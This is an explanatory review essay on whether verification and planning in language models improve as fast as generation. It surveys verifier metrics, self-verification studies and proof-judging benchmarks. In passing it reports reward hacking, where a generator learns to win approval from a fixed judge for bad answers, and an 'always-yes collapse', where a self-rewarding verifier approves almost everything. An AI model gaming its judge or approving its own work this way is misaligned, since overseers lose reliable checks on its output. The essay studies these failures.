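# Do planning and verification improve as fast as generation in AI systems, or do they need separate infrastructure?

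## What would it mean for planning and verification to keep pace with generation?

Large language models are AI systems that learn to write text by training on very large amounts of it, and people now use them to write programs, mathematical proofs, reports and plans. This work involves planning (deciding what to do and in what order), generation (producing the output) and verification (judging whether the output is correct). Models, people and conventional programs can all do each of these. If generation improves faster than the other two, more of the output either goes into use with uncaught mistakes or waits until somebody has time to check it.

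Fixing a bug involves planning, generation and verification. Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery. Someone has to decide what to change, because the fault could be in the basket, the address form, or the function that recalculates the total when a customer corrects an address. Then someone writes the change, called a patch, and someone checks it by running the shop's automated tests, reading the patch and placing a trial order.

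The generator is the model that produces a candidate patch, answer, proof or plan. The verifier judges whether a candidate is correct, and may be a model, a test suite, a proof checker (a program that confirms each step of a proof in a formal language) or a person. The planner chooses the steps or subgoals that lead from the present state to the goal, and may be a model or a search program. These are roles, and one model can fill all three. For example, a coding agent, meaning a model that can open files and run commands by itself, may read the complaint about delivery charges, pick the function to change, write the patch and then review its own work. When a model judges its own answers, researchers call it self-verification.

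Planning is hard to measure, and its measures are less developed than those for verification. If a coding agent's patch fails its tests, the agent may have chosen the wrong function to change or changed the right one badly, and the test results don't show which. Researchers can isolate planning in puzzles with written rules, where a program can execute each step of a proposed plan and check whether it reaches the goal. Elsewhere, they mostly have to infer the plan's quality from whether the whole task succeeds.

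### Why people expect checking to be easier

Filling in a Sudoku can take an hour, but checking the result takes a minute, since every row, column and box must hold each digit once. Computer science generalizes this contrast with two classes of problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe they do, and nobody knows a fast way to solve Sudoku on ever larger grids.

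*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, collects everyday cases in which checking something is easier than producing it, about as hard, or harder. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while a layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that anyone could propose in a sentence would take years to test. Even in the Instagram case, a layperson can see that the photographs load but can't see whether a stranger can read private messages. The delivery bug is also only partly easy to check, because repeating the order that went wrong takes seconds, but making sure that the patch spoils no other order means reasoning about orders that nobody has placed yet.

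Wei adds that preparation can make verification easier. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but once somebody has written test cases with ample coverage, checking any given solution is quick. How easy a solution is to check therefore depends on both the task and what people have already built to check it.

The distinction between P and NP also applies only when a model checks a computation that it could not carry out. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that researchers use one phrase for this and for other phenomena. A model may recognise a fact that it fails to recall, much as a person picks a name from a list, or it may prefer prose better than any it can write.

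P and NP describe how much longer the best possible method takes as problems get larger. They do not describe what a trained model has learned or how much more the next model will learn, so verification can always be easier than generation and still improve more slowly. Its advantage is also unreliable: in *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), most of the models tested on small Sudokus gained nothing from checking their own answers.

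An experiment by Davidson and colleagues shows that verification can be ahead of generation even while generation is improving faster. They trained eight open models from four families on sentences stating invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a nonexistent disease, and tested the models after every pass through the sentences. The models could confirm the right answer before they could produce it. Verification stayed ahead for a good part of the training, but generation caught up in most of the models, so it was improving faster during the later part of that period. Learning one-step invented facts is very different from writing or checking a software patch, so the result doesn't settle whether the same is true for code.

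Easy checking may speed up generation in particular. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, because training by trial and reward requires a way to score many attempts. If he is right, generators improve fastest where a good checker already exists, while the checker itself, such as a test suite, stays the same.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) treats the question as settled in a section headed "Generation Has Scaled; Verification Has Not". Its evidence is reward hacking, in which a generator trained hard enough against a fixed, learned judge learns to win approval for bad answers. This is a real problem, but separate measurements are needed to show whether judges improve more slowly than generators when developers keep updating both.

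### Three ways to compare the rates

One approach is to test the same models on both generation and verification. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematics. It tested a set of models on proving 245 university-level statements and on judging 888 proofs that experts had already marked. Repeating both tests as new models are released would show how fast each ability improves.

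The curves for generation and verification have no common unit. A model that guesses will prove almost nothing, but if half of the proofs it checks are valid, it will judge about half of them correctly. Davidson and colleagues correct for guessing by subtracting the score that a verifier would earn by always giving the more common verdict. If one candidate in ten is wrong, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so only accuracy above 90% counts. Even after this correction, the score depends on which wrong candidates the testers include. As Davidson and colleagues note, rejecting "Banana" as the capital of France is much easier than rejecting "London". Kong and colleagues kept plausible proofs on which a model verifier gave different verdicts on different runs, and dropped those it judged without trouble. This makes the test demanding, so a verifier could score low on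 it and still do well on ordinary proofs.

Researchers can instead give successive models the same verification test and compare their scores. This measures the rate of improvement directly, as long as the answer key remains more reliable than the models. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) re-read proofs that human graders had passed but a model verifier had rejected, which the test counts as the verifier's mistakes. Of ten such proofs rejected by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a strong model from Google, eight contained a critical error that the graders had missed. Of twenty rejected by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, one did. The samples are small and the team did the re-reading itself, but the results suggest that the test marks down the best verifiers for correct rejections, which makes their improvement look slower than it is.

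A fixed test can also overstate how well verification keeps pace, because its wrong answers come from the generators of a particular year, and better generators make different mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's work on more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On the mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The team compared generators on problems where every generator had produced at least one wrong answer, so the drop does not come simply from strong models failing on harder problems.

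Their reading of individual cases suggests a reason. Weak models contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong models make one mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution is coherent but wrong. Some of the drop for Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B could reflect similarities between models from the same developer, but the general pattern held for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas. The models were mostly modest in size and are now old, so the percentages themselves should not be applied to current systems.

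In the shop, a weak generator might produce a patch that crashes at checkout, which any test will catch. A stronger one might fix the double charge but accidentally remove the tax on foreign orders. If the test suite contains no foreign order, the patch passes. A verifier could therefore improve every year on a fixed collection of crashing patches while becoming less accurate on the patches that arrive for review.

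The remaining comparison, and the one that matters most to the shop, is how much error remains in what the whole system delivers. It reflects the mistakes the generator actually makes, but it doesn't show why delivered errors fall. They can fall because the generator makes fewer mistakes, even if the verifier stays the same or gets worse, and seeing this requires some arithmetic.

### Scoring the verifier by itself

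Suppose a generator writes one patch for each of 100 bugs and gets 60 right. A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct patches it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong patches it rejects. A wrong patch it accepts is a false positive, and a correct patch it rejects is a false negative. With a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 correct patches and 12 of the 40 wrong ones.

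Neither rate means much alone, because a verifier that accepts everything has a perfect TPR. Many studies therefore combine them in a balanced F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which Huang and colleagues write as

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR).

For the verifier above, the harmonic mean is 78.8%. It is low if either rate is low, so a verifier that accepts everything scores zero. Statisticians also use the name "balanced F1" for a different formula, which *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) gives as 2 × TPR / (2 + TPR − TNR). A verifier with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 40% scores 55% on the harmonic mean and 72% on the other formula, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

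The harmonic mean has an oddity of its own. A verifier that flips a coin has a TPR and a TNR of 50% and so scores 50%, which looks like partial competence. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of checking programs for AI agents, uses the sum TPR + TNR − 100 instead, on which the coin scores zero and a perfect verifier scores 100. Checkers that crash or run out of time earn no credit there, which is sensible, since a checker that gives no verdict is no help to the person waiting for one. (Kong and colleagues also call the judging half of their own benchmark VerifierBench; the two are unrelated.)

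Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the measure most likely to mislead. The verifier above is right in 82 cases out of 100. If its TNR falls from 70% to 40% while it checks a generator that is right 90% of the time, its accuracy rises to 85%, because most of the answers it checks are now correct and accepting them is usually right.

### Scoring the generator and verifier together

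The rates so far say how well a verifier sorts good from bad. They leave open how much better off anyone is for using it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain for that purpose:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the solver is the generator. The formula is based on a loop in which the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. With unlimited tries, the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the precision, so the gain is the improvement the loop would bring in that case. The real improvement may be smaller if only a few tries are allowed.

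Song and colleagues had earlier defined the generation-verification gap in a more general form. Write J for the average score of a set of answers, f for the generator and g for the verifier. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after g has filtered or reweighted them) − J(f's answers).

The filter may accept or reject each answer, or it may give more weight to answers the verifier scores higher. A larger gap means a more useful verifier. Song and colleagues point out that a generator with 99% accuracy leaves room for a gap of at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. They therefore add a relative gap, which divides the rise in accuracy on each problem by the largest possible rise on that problem, then averages over problems.

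If every bug is equally hard for the generator and the verifier outputs only yes or no, the gap equals the verifier gain. The table gives this value for three cases: the original pairing, a better generator with the same verifier, and a better generator whose remaining errors are subtler, so the verifier catches fewer of them.

| | 60% generator | 90% generator, same verifier | 90% generator, subtler errors |
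|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| TNR | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 81.8% | 96.4% | 93.1% |
| Gain (absolute) | 21.8 points | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Gain as a share of the room left | 55% | 64% | 31% |
| Balanced F1 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 55.4% |

The first column uses the counts above. Of the 66 accepted patches, 54 are correct, which is 81.8%, or 21.8 points more than 60%. In the middle column, the generator gets 90 patches right, and the verifier accepts 81 of those and 3 of the 10 wrong ones. In the last column, the verifier accepts 6 of the 10 wrong patches.

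The verifier is the same in the first two columns, but the absolute gain falls from 21.8 points to 6.4. A researcher who plotted that number over time would report that verification was losing its value. The relative gain rises from 55% to 64%, which would look like progress, and balanced F1 does not change. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. In the last column, every measure of the verifier's contribution is lower than in the middle one, but the shop still gets better patches than it did at the start (93.1% compared with 81.8%).

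Odds separate the generator's contribution from the verifier's. A generator that is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the verifier multiplies those odds by TPR / (1 − TNR), which is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. The accepted patches then have odds of 4.5 to 1, which is again 81.8%. For the 90% generator, the same factor raises the odds from 9 to 27. With a TNR of 40%, the factor is only 1.5, where 1 would mean the verifier contributed nothing.

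"Keeping pace" can therefore mean several things. When the generator is 90% accurate, a verifier cannot maintain its absolute gain of 21.8 points, because only 10 points are left to gain. It could maintain its relative gain of 55% even if its TNR fell from 70% to about 61%. To keep multiplying the odds by 3 at the same TPR, it would have to hold its TNR at 70% on errors that had become harder to detect, which would require it to improve.

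Because some bugs are harder than others, two papers can report different gains from identical verdicts if they average differently. Suppose the 60% generator is right 90% of the time on half of the bugs and 30% of the time on the other half, with the same verifier. Pooling all the accepted patches gives a gain of 21.8 points. Calculating the gain for each bug and then averaging, as Song and colleagues do, gives 16.3 points. Zhou and colleagues also average by problem. The pooled figure is higher because the accepted patches include more for easy bugs, so part of the gain comes from the change in the mix of bugs.

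The gain in precision doesn't account for discarded work or volume. A verifier that accepted only one in every hundred correct patches, and no wrong ones, would have perfect precision, but the generator would have to write a great many patches to get one accepted. At the start, 12 wrong patches got through for every 100 written. If the better generator writes 1,000 patches in the same time and the verifier's TNR is 40%, 60 wrong patches get through, five times as many, even though each accepted patch is more likely to be correct than before.

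### Two opposite uses of "generation-verification gap"

The term "generation-verification gap" has a second definition. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) uses it to mean how far a real verifier falls short of a perfect one. The generator writes K candidates for each problem, and the verifier picks one. Pass@K is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, which is also the share a perfect verifier would get right. The gap is Pass@K minus the share of problems for which the real verifier picks a correct candidate. Under this definition, a smaller gap is better.

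Suppose a model writes ten patches for each bug, and for 95% of bugs at least one of the ten works. A patch picked at random works 60% of the time, and the patch the verifier ranks highest works 80% of the time. Song and colleagues define the gap as the verifier's improvement over a random pick, which is 20 points here. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it as the verifier's shortfall from the 95% that perfect selection would achieve, which is 15 points. If a better verifier's top-ranked patch works 90% of the time, the first gap grows to 30 points and the second shrinks to 5. The two gaps always add up to the same total for a fixed set of patches, here 35 points, so a growing gap means better verification under the first definition and worse verification under the second.

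Davidson and colleagues use another variant, which can be negative. For a model that judges its own answers, they subtract its accuracy at answering from its accuracy at judging. Using the numbers in the table, the gap is plus 22 points for the 60% generator (82 minus 60) and minus 2 for the 90% generator with the same verifier (88 minus 90), even though filtering still raises the 90% generator's accuracy by 6.4 points. By this measure, a model can be worse at judging than at answering and still become more accurate by judging its answers. Here, "generation-verification gap" means the rise in accuracy, as Song and colleagues define it, unless otherwise noted.

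### What counts as separate infrastructure

Asking the coding agent to review its own patch takes one more request and no new infrastructure. Separate infrastructure is anything people build to plan or check work, beyond asking the generator to do it, and it comes in three grades.

The lightest form of separate infrastructure is a second model, either one from a different developer that reads the patch and gives a verdict, or one that only plans and splits the repair into steps before the generator starts. A second model is easy to add and works on nearly any kind of output, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe model judges as noisy, inconsistent and prone to accepting wrong answers. How much the second model helps depends partly on how different it is from the generator. Lu and colleagues found larger gains when the two came from different model families than when they came from the same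 one.

A mechanical checker judges an output by running a procedure. For the shop, the checker is the test suite; for mathematics, it may be Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The counterpart in planning is a search program that finds a sequence of steps once somebody has written down the rules and the goal. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* says a verifier's acceptances must track the truth, it must take far less computation to run than the generator, and a generator must not be able to learn to fool it. According to the paper, only proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games meet these requirements. That is generous to program execution, since the patch that drops the foreign tax runs without error. A mechanical checker compares the output with a specification, the written statement of what the output must satisfy, and cannot detect violations of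 requirements the specification leaves out. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also note that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof.

The boundary between these two grades has begun to blur because models now write checkers too, including the programs that *VerifierBench* tests. These checkers run mechanically, but a model decided what they should look for. If that model misread the complaint about delivery charges, its checker will apply the same misreading every time it runs.

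Organised human review is the most expensive grade. A colleague who knows the shop must read each patch before it goes live, and somebody decides which bugs are worth fixing. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call human evaluation expensive, noisy and difficult to scale. But the colleague may remember that the shop sells abroad and ask why no test covers foreign sales.

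## Do better generators make better verifiers?

Verification would keep pace with generation without separate work if models got better at reviewing patches as fast as they got better at writing them. This is plausible, because a model that can solve a problem can compare its own solution with the one it is checking. However, in "The Generative AI Paradox" (2023), Peter West and colleagues argued that a model's ability to generate can exceed its ability to understand. If they are right, a model could learn to write patches that it cannot judge.

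Researchers have since tested many models in both roles and found that models that solve more problems generally also judge answers more accurately. Zhou and colleagues found a strong correlation in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, and Lu and colleagues found that verifier accuracy tends to rise with solving accuracy. How much the judging helps is less predictable and depends heavily on whose answers the model judges.

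### Models checking their own answers

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Base models have been trained to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions or reason at length. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in GSM8K (1,320 grade-school word problems) and MATH (5,000 competition problems), then judged each answer. The team obtained these judgments in several ways, such as having the model explain its reasoning and then rate the answer from 1 to 10, or measuring the probability it gave to the word "Correct".

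The smallest models gained nothing under nearly all of these methods, although they could solve some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap (the share of the possible improvement that filtering achieves) rose steadily with pretraining computation, at least when the models gave ratings from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises with the logarithm of this computation, so each tenfold increase would add about the same number of percentage points, though that number would differ between model families.

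The absolute gap showed no such trend. In the Qwen-2 family, filtering by ratings raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), 2.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points for the 72-billion-parameter one. The larger models made fewer errors before filtering, so a similar gain in points removed a larger share of their errors.

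A model can also train repeatedly on the answers it has accepted. When Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, the gap shrank nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models. By then, the generator was already producing answers that its own verifier accepted. Its answers also became less varied. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the chance of at least one correct answer in a large batch fell, perhaps because the verifier had rejected correct but unusual answers.

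A year later, Lu and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result on size. They tested 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles, commonsense questions and science exams. Most of their verifier comparisons used 21 post-trained models. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which developers had trained to reason at length, gained almost nothing.

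Lu and colleagues suggest that these reasoning models have already checked their work. The models write out long working before they answer and can fix mistakes they notice on the way, which leaves little for a separate round of checking to find. To test this, the team searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5, the older families that did gain something from self-verification. Song and colleagues had studied only base models from older families, so both results could be right.

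This explanation is reasonable, but a keyword count is weak evidence for it. The four families differ in many other ways, and a model can write "let me check" without finding a mistake. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses which found that most such checks have little effect on the final answer. If so, they can't have removed the benefit of a later check. A better test would be to stop a reasoning model from checking while it solves a problem and measure whether a separate check then helps more.

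Part of the disagreement may also come from the different measures used. Song and colleagues found their trend only in the relative gap, while Lu and colleagues report the absolute gain, which can shrink as a model's accuracy rises even if the relative gain holds steady. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because Lu and colleagues also found that better solvers accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, and that share does not shrink just because there are fewer wrong answers to judge.

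### Models checking each other's answers

When a model judges its own answers, changing the model changes both the generator and the verifier. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by pairing models of different sizes within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. Holding the other model fixed, they found that the gain from verification grew with the verifier's size and shrank with the generator's. A verifier therefore has to improve to provide the same gain on a better generator's answers.

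Lu and colleagues compared models verifying their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Strong reasoning models gained least from verifying their own answers, somewhat more from verifying those of other models in the same family, and most from verifying those of other families. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself and its own family, though it accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

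The team also compared Qwen models before and after post-training, which raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% in the Qwen2.5 family and 35.4% in Qwen3. In both families, the trained models rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones. Post-training reduced the gain from self-verification but increased the gain from verifying other families' answers, especially for Qwen3.

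Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards familiar reasoning. They measured how similar any two models' solutions were, using a program that represents the meaning of text as numbers. Among 108 pairings of models from different families, verifiers whose own solutions resembled the generator's were more likely to accept wrong answers and produced smaller gains. A second measure of similarity showed the same pattern. For the online shop, this suggests that if the coding agent forgets the tax on foreign orders, a reviewer that would have written a similar patch is more likely to miss the mistake.

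The advantage of crossing families may be somewhat smaller than these results suggest. Lu and colleagues averaged each verifier's results over all the generators outside its family. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were the best solvers, so a Qwen3 verifier judged mostly weaker generators from other families but strong ones from its own. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers catch fewer mistakes from strong generators, so some of the difference could come from the generator's strength rather than its family. Base models add to this problem because Lu and colleagues counted them as separate families, so their cross-family results included trained Qwen3 verifiers judging the much weaker Qwen3 base models.

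### When a stronger verifier adds little

Developers often use the strongest model they can afford as the verifier. Zhou and colleagues tested when this is worthwhile, using 14 open models and GPT-4o, a commercial model OpenAI released in 2024. They scored each problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but the share of wrong answers they rejected followed no clear pattern. The team's reading of individual cases suggests that verifiers reject more correct answers on hard problems because they often work out their own solution to compare against, and that solution is more likely to be wrong when the problem is hard.

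How much a verifier's own solving ability mattered also depended on the difficulty:

- On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) rose a little among the weakest models and then levelled off around 65%, where guessing would score 50%. On hard knowledge questions, it stayed flat across the whole range of models.
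- On easy problems, verification rose with solving ability until models solved about 90%. Above that, models with almost the same solving score differed widely as verifiers, so a solving benchmark was a poor guide to which one to choose.

In these studies, verification most clearly failed to keep pace with generation on hard mathematics problems. Some models solved many more of these problems than others but were hardly better at judging answers to them.

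Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with a much smaller verifier, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on problems of medium difficulty with answers from weak or middling generators. It was smaller on very easy or very hard problems, and when the generator was strong. On reasoning about text, with the strongest of three generators, Qwen2.5-7B rejected a larger share of the wrong answers than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o was still slightly better overall because it accepted more of the correct ones.

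A verifier that uses little compute may not be good enough in these cases, because often neither verifier helped much. At both extremes of difficulty, filtering raised accuracy by about 10 points or less. Fairly weak generators gained the most from verification. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o's filtering of both models' answers narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger, more accurate Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

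A comparison between a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o isn't enough to support the team's conclusion that larger verifiers alone can't overcome these limits. In the team's additional tests, verifiers trained to reason at length did better and showed a different pattern in rejecting wrong answers. Stronger reasoning models might therefore help where GPT-4o did not.

### Whether facts behave like mathematics

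A wrong calculation often contains a step that doesn't follow, but a wrong date usually has no such visible error. Song and colleagues suspected that a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either, so they tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 trivia questions. The largest model answered 41% correctly, and checking its own answers raised this by only about 0.3 percentage points. On small Sudokus, checking raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. Lu and colleagues likewise found larger gains on mathematics and logic than on questions that depend on knowledge.

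Davidson and colleagues nevertheless found a large difference between recalling facts and recognising them. Besides the small models they trained on invented facts, they tested the commercial models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on three kinds of real facts from 2002 to 2024: the closing value of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores, and winning lottery numbers. They chose these because the web covers the share index heavily, basketball scores less, and lottery numbers hardly at all.

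The models could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts. They could recognise somewhat better-covered facts but often failed to recall them, and they could do both with heavily covered facts. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of the correct scores proposed to it and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

The two results are compatible if models are especially likely to accept their own mistakes. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves, while Song and colleagues asked models to judge wrong answers they had just produced. GPT 5.4 may easily reject a wrong score that someone else made up but accept one it produced from memory. A model may therefore be much better at checking facts in a person's draft than in its own.

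The methods that improve verification also differ between facts and mathematics. For facts, giving GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 more time to reason did not meaningfully improve either recall or overall verification. It made the OpenAI models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. Distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, had a wider gap between recall and recognition. They kept more of the larger model's ability to confirm true statements than of its ability to reject false ones, which is a drawback in a cheap verifier.

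Later training also affects the two abilities differently. When Davidson and colleagues trained their small models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and then stabilised. When they replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a milder version of this mistake with the weekly American music charts. They rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than one that had held the position in question a week earlier or later. Verification can therefore be more reliable than generation on established facts but less reliable on facts that have changed.

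### Training to solve and training to check

Comparing finished models can't show whether learning to solve problems makes a model better at checking solutions, because developers usually change many things at once. Experiments that train the same model in different ways give better evidence.

Chen and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. One copy of each model earned rewards for solving mathematics problems, and another earned them only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The team then tested how well each copy judged another model's solutions, and how well it solved problems from six benchmarks.

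| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging accuracy before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Judging accuracy after training to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Judging accuracy after training to check | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| Solving accuracy after training to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Solving accuracy after training to check | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |

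Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve checking correspondingly. This fits the two smaller models, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.4 points in judging from learning to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 it gained from learning to check. The smallest model may also have had little to transfer, because training raised its accuracy on MATH problems only from 52.2% to 54.2%, measured by its most common answer to each problem. Three small models are too few to establish whether transfer keeps growing with size, but the largest one's gain doesn't support assuming that transfer never happens.

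Training models to check answers made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve. The model had to judge each answer without seeing the correct one, so it often had to work out the problem itself, and the training told it whether its verdict was right. The 7-billion-parameter model that learned to check also wrote solutions about a quarter as long. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best for that model, reaching 40.3% on the six benchmarks, compared with 37.2% when both were mixed into every training step.

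How well a model judges its own answers also depends on the subject it was trained on. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following, and multi-step tool use. Each trained model then judged its own answers, once from the final answer alone and once with all the reasoning. Across the subjects, models that solved more problems tended to score higher when judging final answers (a correlation of 0.63) but lower when judging full reasoning (−0.53).

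The positive correlation may come mostly from the scoring method. The paper appears to score verdicts by plain accuracy, and better solvers have more correct answers to accept. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 56% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and scored 72.9% when judging its final answers. Training on mathematics raised these figures to 77.7% and 81.2%. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 56% before training and 77.7% after, so the model's lead over such a judge fell from about 17 points to less than 4.

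Training on tool use gives a cleaner result, because it improved the model's checking while leaving its score on competition mathematics almost unchanged at 57.6%. Its accuracy in judging the full reasoning on those problems rose from 91.8% to 95.3%, and its average over four subjects rose from 83.3% to 91.1%. The paper's explanation is that a model using tools has to keep reading what each tool returns and deciding whether its plan is working.

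Training on all five subjects at once, by contrast, produced one of the best solvers, but the average score for judging full reasoning fell to 58.1%. On instruction-following tasks, that score was 27.5%, even though the model got 93.5% of the tasks right. If the score is plain accuracy, most of the mistakes must have been failures to accept good answers. Training separate models and then combining them gave similar solving scores and preserved most of the ability to judge.

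In other experiments, reinforcement learning made verifiers more lenient. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes tiny models of 4 and 16 million parameters that learned to multiply and check their steps. Reinforcement learning made them reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones. Lu and colleagues saw the same change when Qwen models judged their own work.

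Leniency becomes a much bigger problem when a model's own verdicts supply its rewards. Chen and colleagues avoided this by comparing every verdict with a known correct answer. Without such an answer, a model can raise its reward either by writing better responses or by approving more of them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the result "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier approves almost everything and the generator therefore stops learning which responses are better. Training a model to verify therefore needs some outside source of correct verdicts, which is hardest to get for tasks that don't already have a good checker.

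### From comparisons between models to rates

Most of these studies compare models that differ in size or ability, not successive models over time. A correlation between solving and checking also doesn't show how fast one improves relative to the other. If checking accuracy rose 2 points for every 10-point rise in solving accuracy, the two would be perfectly correlated, but checking accuracy would be rising only a fifth as fast.

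Comparing models of different sizes is also a poor way to judge how verification changes over time, because developers change how they train models as well as how large they make them. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from self-verification in later reasoning models, whereas extending Song and colleagues' trend for base models would have suggested that stronger models would capture a growing share of the possible gain. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the nearest these studies come to following one developer's models through time, the ability to check other model families' work improved along with solving, but self-verification did not.

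Apart from GPT-4o, the mathematics results come from open models of at most 72 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues' comparison of training to solve with training to check used models of at most 7 billion. Davidson and colleagues tested much newer commercial models, but only on short facts, where extra reasoning made little difference. Self-verification was absent in the smallest base models and appeared in larger ones, so results from small models can underestimate what larger ones can do. Tests on small models can also miss problems that arise in stronger ones, such as mistakes that are harder to spot.

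## Can models check mathematical proofs as well as they write them?

Mathematical proofs in ordinary English allow the most direct comparison between generation and verification. Researchers can have the same model write some proofs and judge others, then use mathematicians' verdicts to score both. A proof may have no final answer to look up, and one that reaches the right conclusion may still contain an error, so both tasks require following a long argument.

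### Proving and judging on one benchmark

AdvancedMathBench, a benchmark that Kong and colleagues published in July 2026, has 245 statements to prove, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. It also has 888 model-written proofs to judge. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the errors in these proofs as fatal if they break the argument, or recoverable if they need only a local repair.

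One of the proofs is meant to show that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. It shows that only the circle meets a condition that any shortest curve must meet, and concludes that the circle is the shortest. The experts called this step fatal because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. They marked a mistaken sign convention in an earlier step as recoverable.

The benchmark counts a proof as correct only if it contains neither kind of error. Under this strict rule, a verifier that accepts a sound argument with one notation slip scores no better than one that misses a fatal flaw.

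Kong and colleagues score each verifier in two ways, once on its verdict alone and once on its verdict and reasons. For the second score, another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the reasons with the experts' notes, and a correct rejection gets full, three-quarters or half credit depending on how well they match. This comparison is much easier than judging a proof, and gpt-oss-120b agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

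The table gives the results in percent for six of the ten models. GPT-5.5 appears twice, at the "high" and "xhigh" settings for how long it reasons.

| Model | Undergraduate statements proved | Qualifying-exam statements proved | Flawed proofs rejected (TNR) | Valid proofs accepted (TPR) | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5 | 48.9 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
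| GPT-5.5-high | 53.3 | 46.1 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 37.9 | 96.4 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 65.0 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
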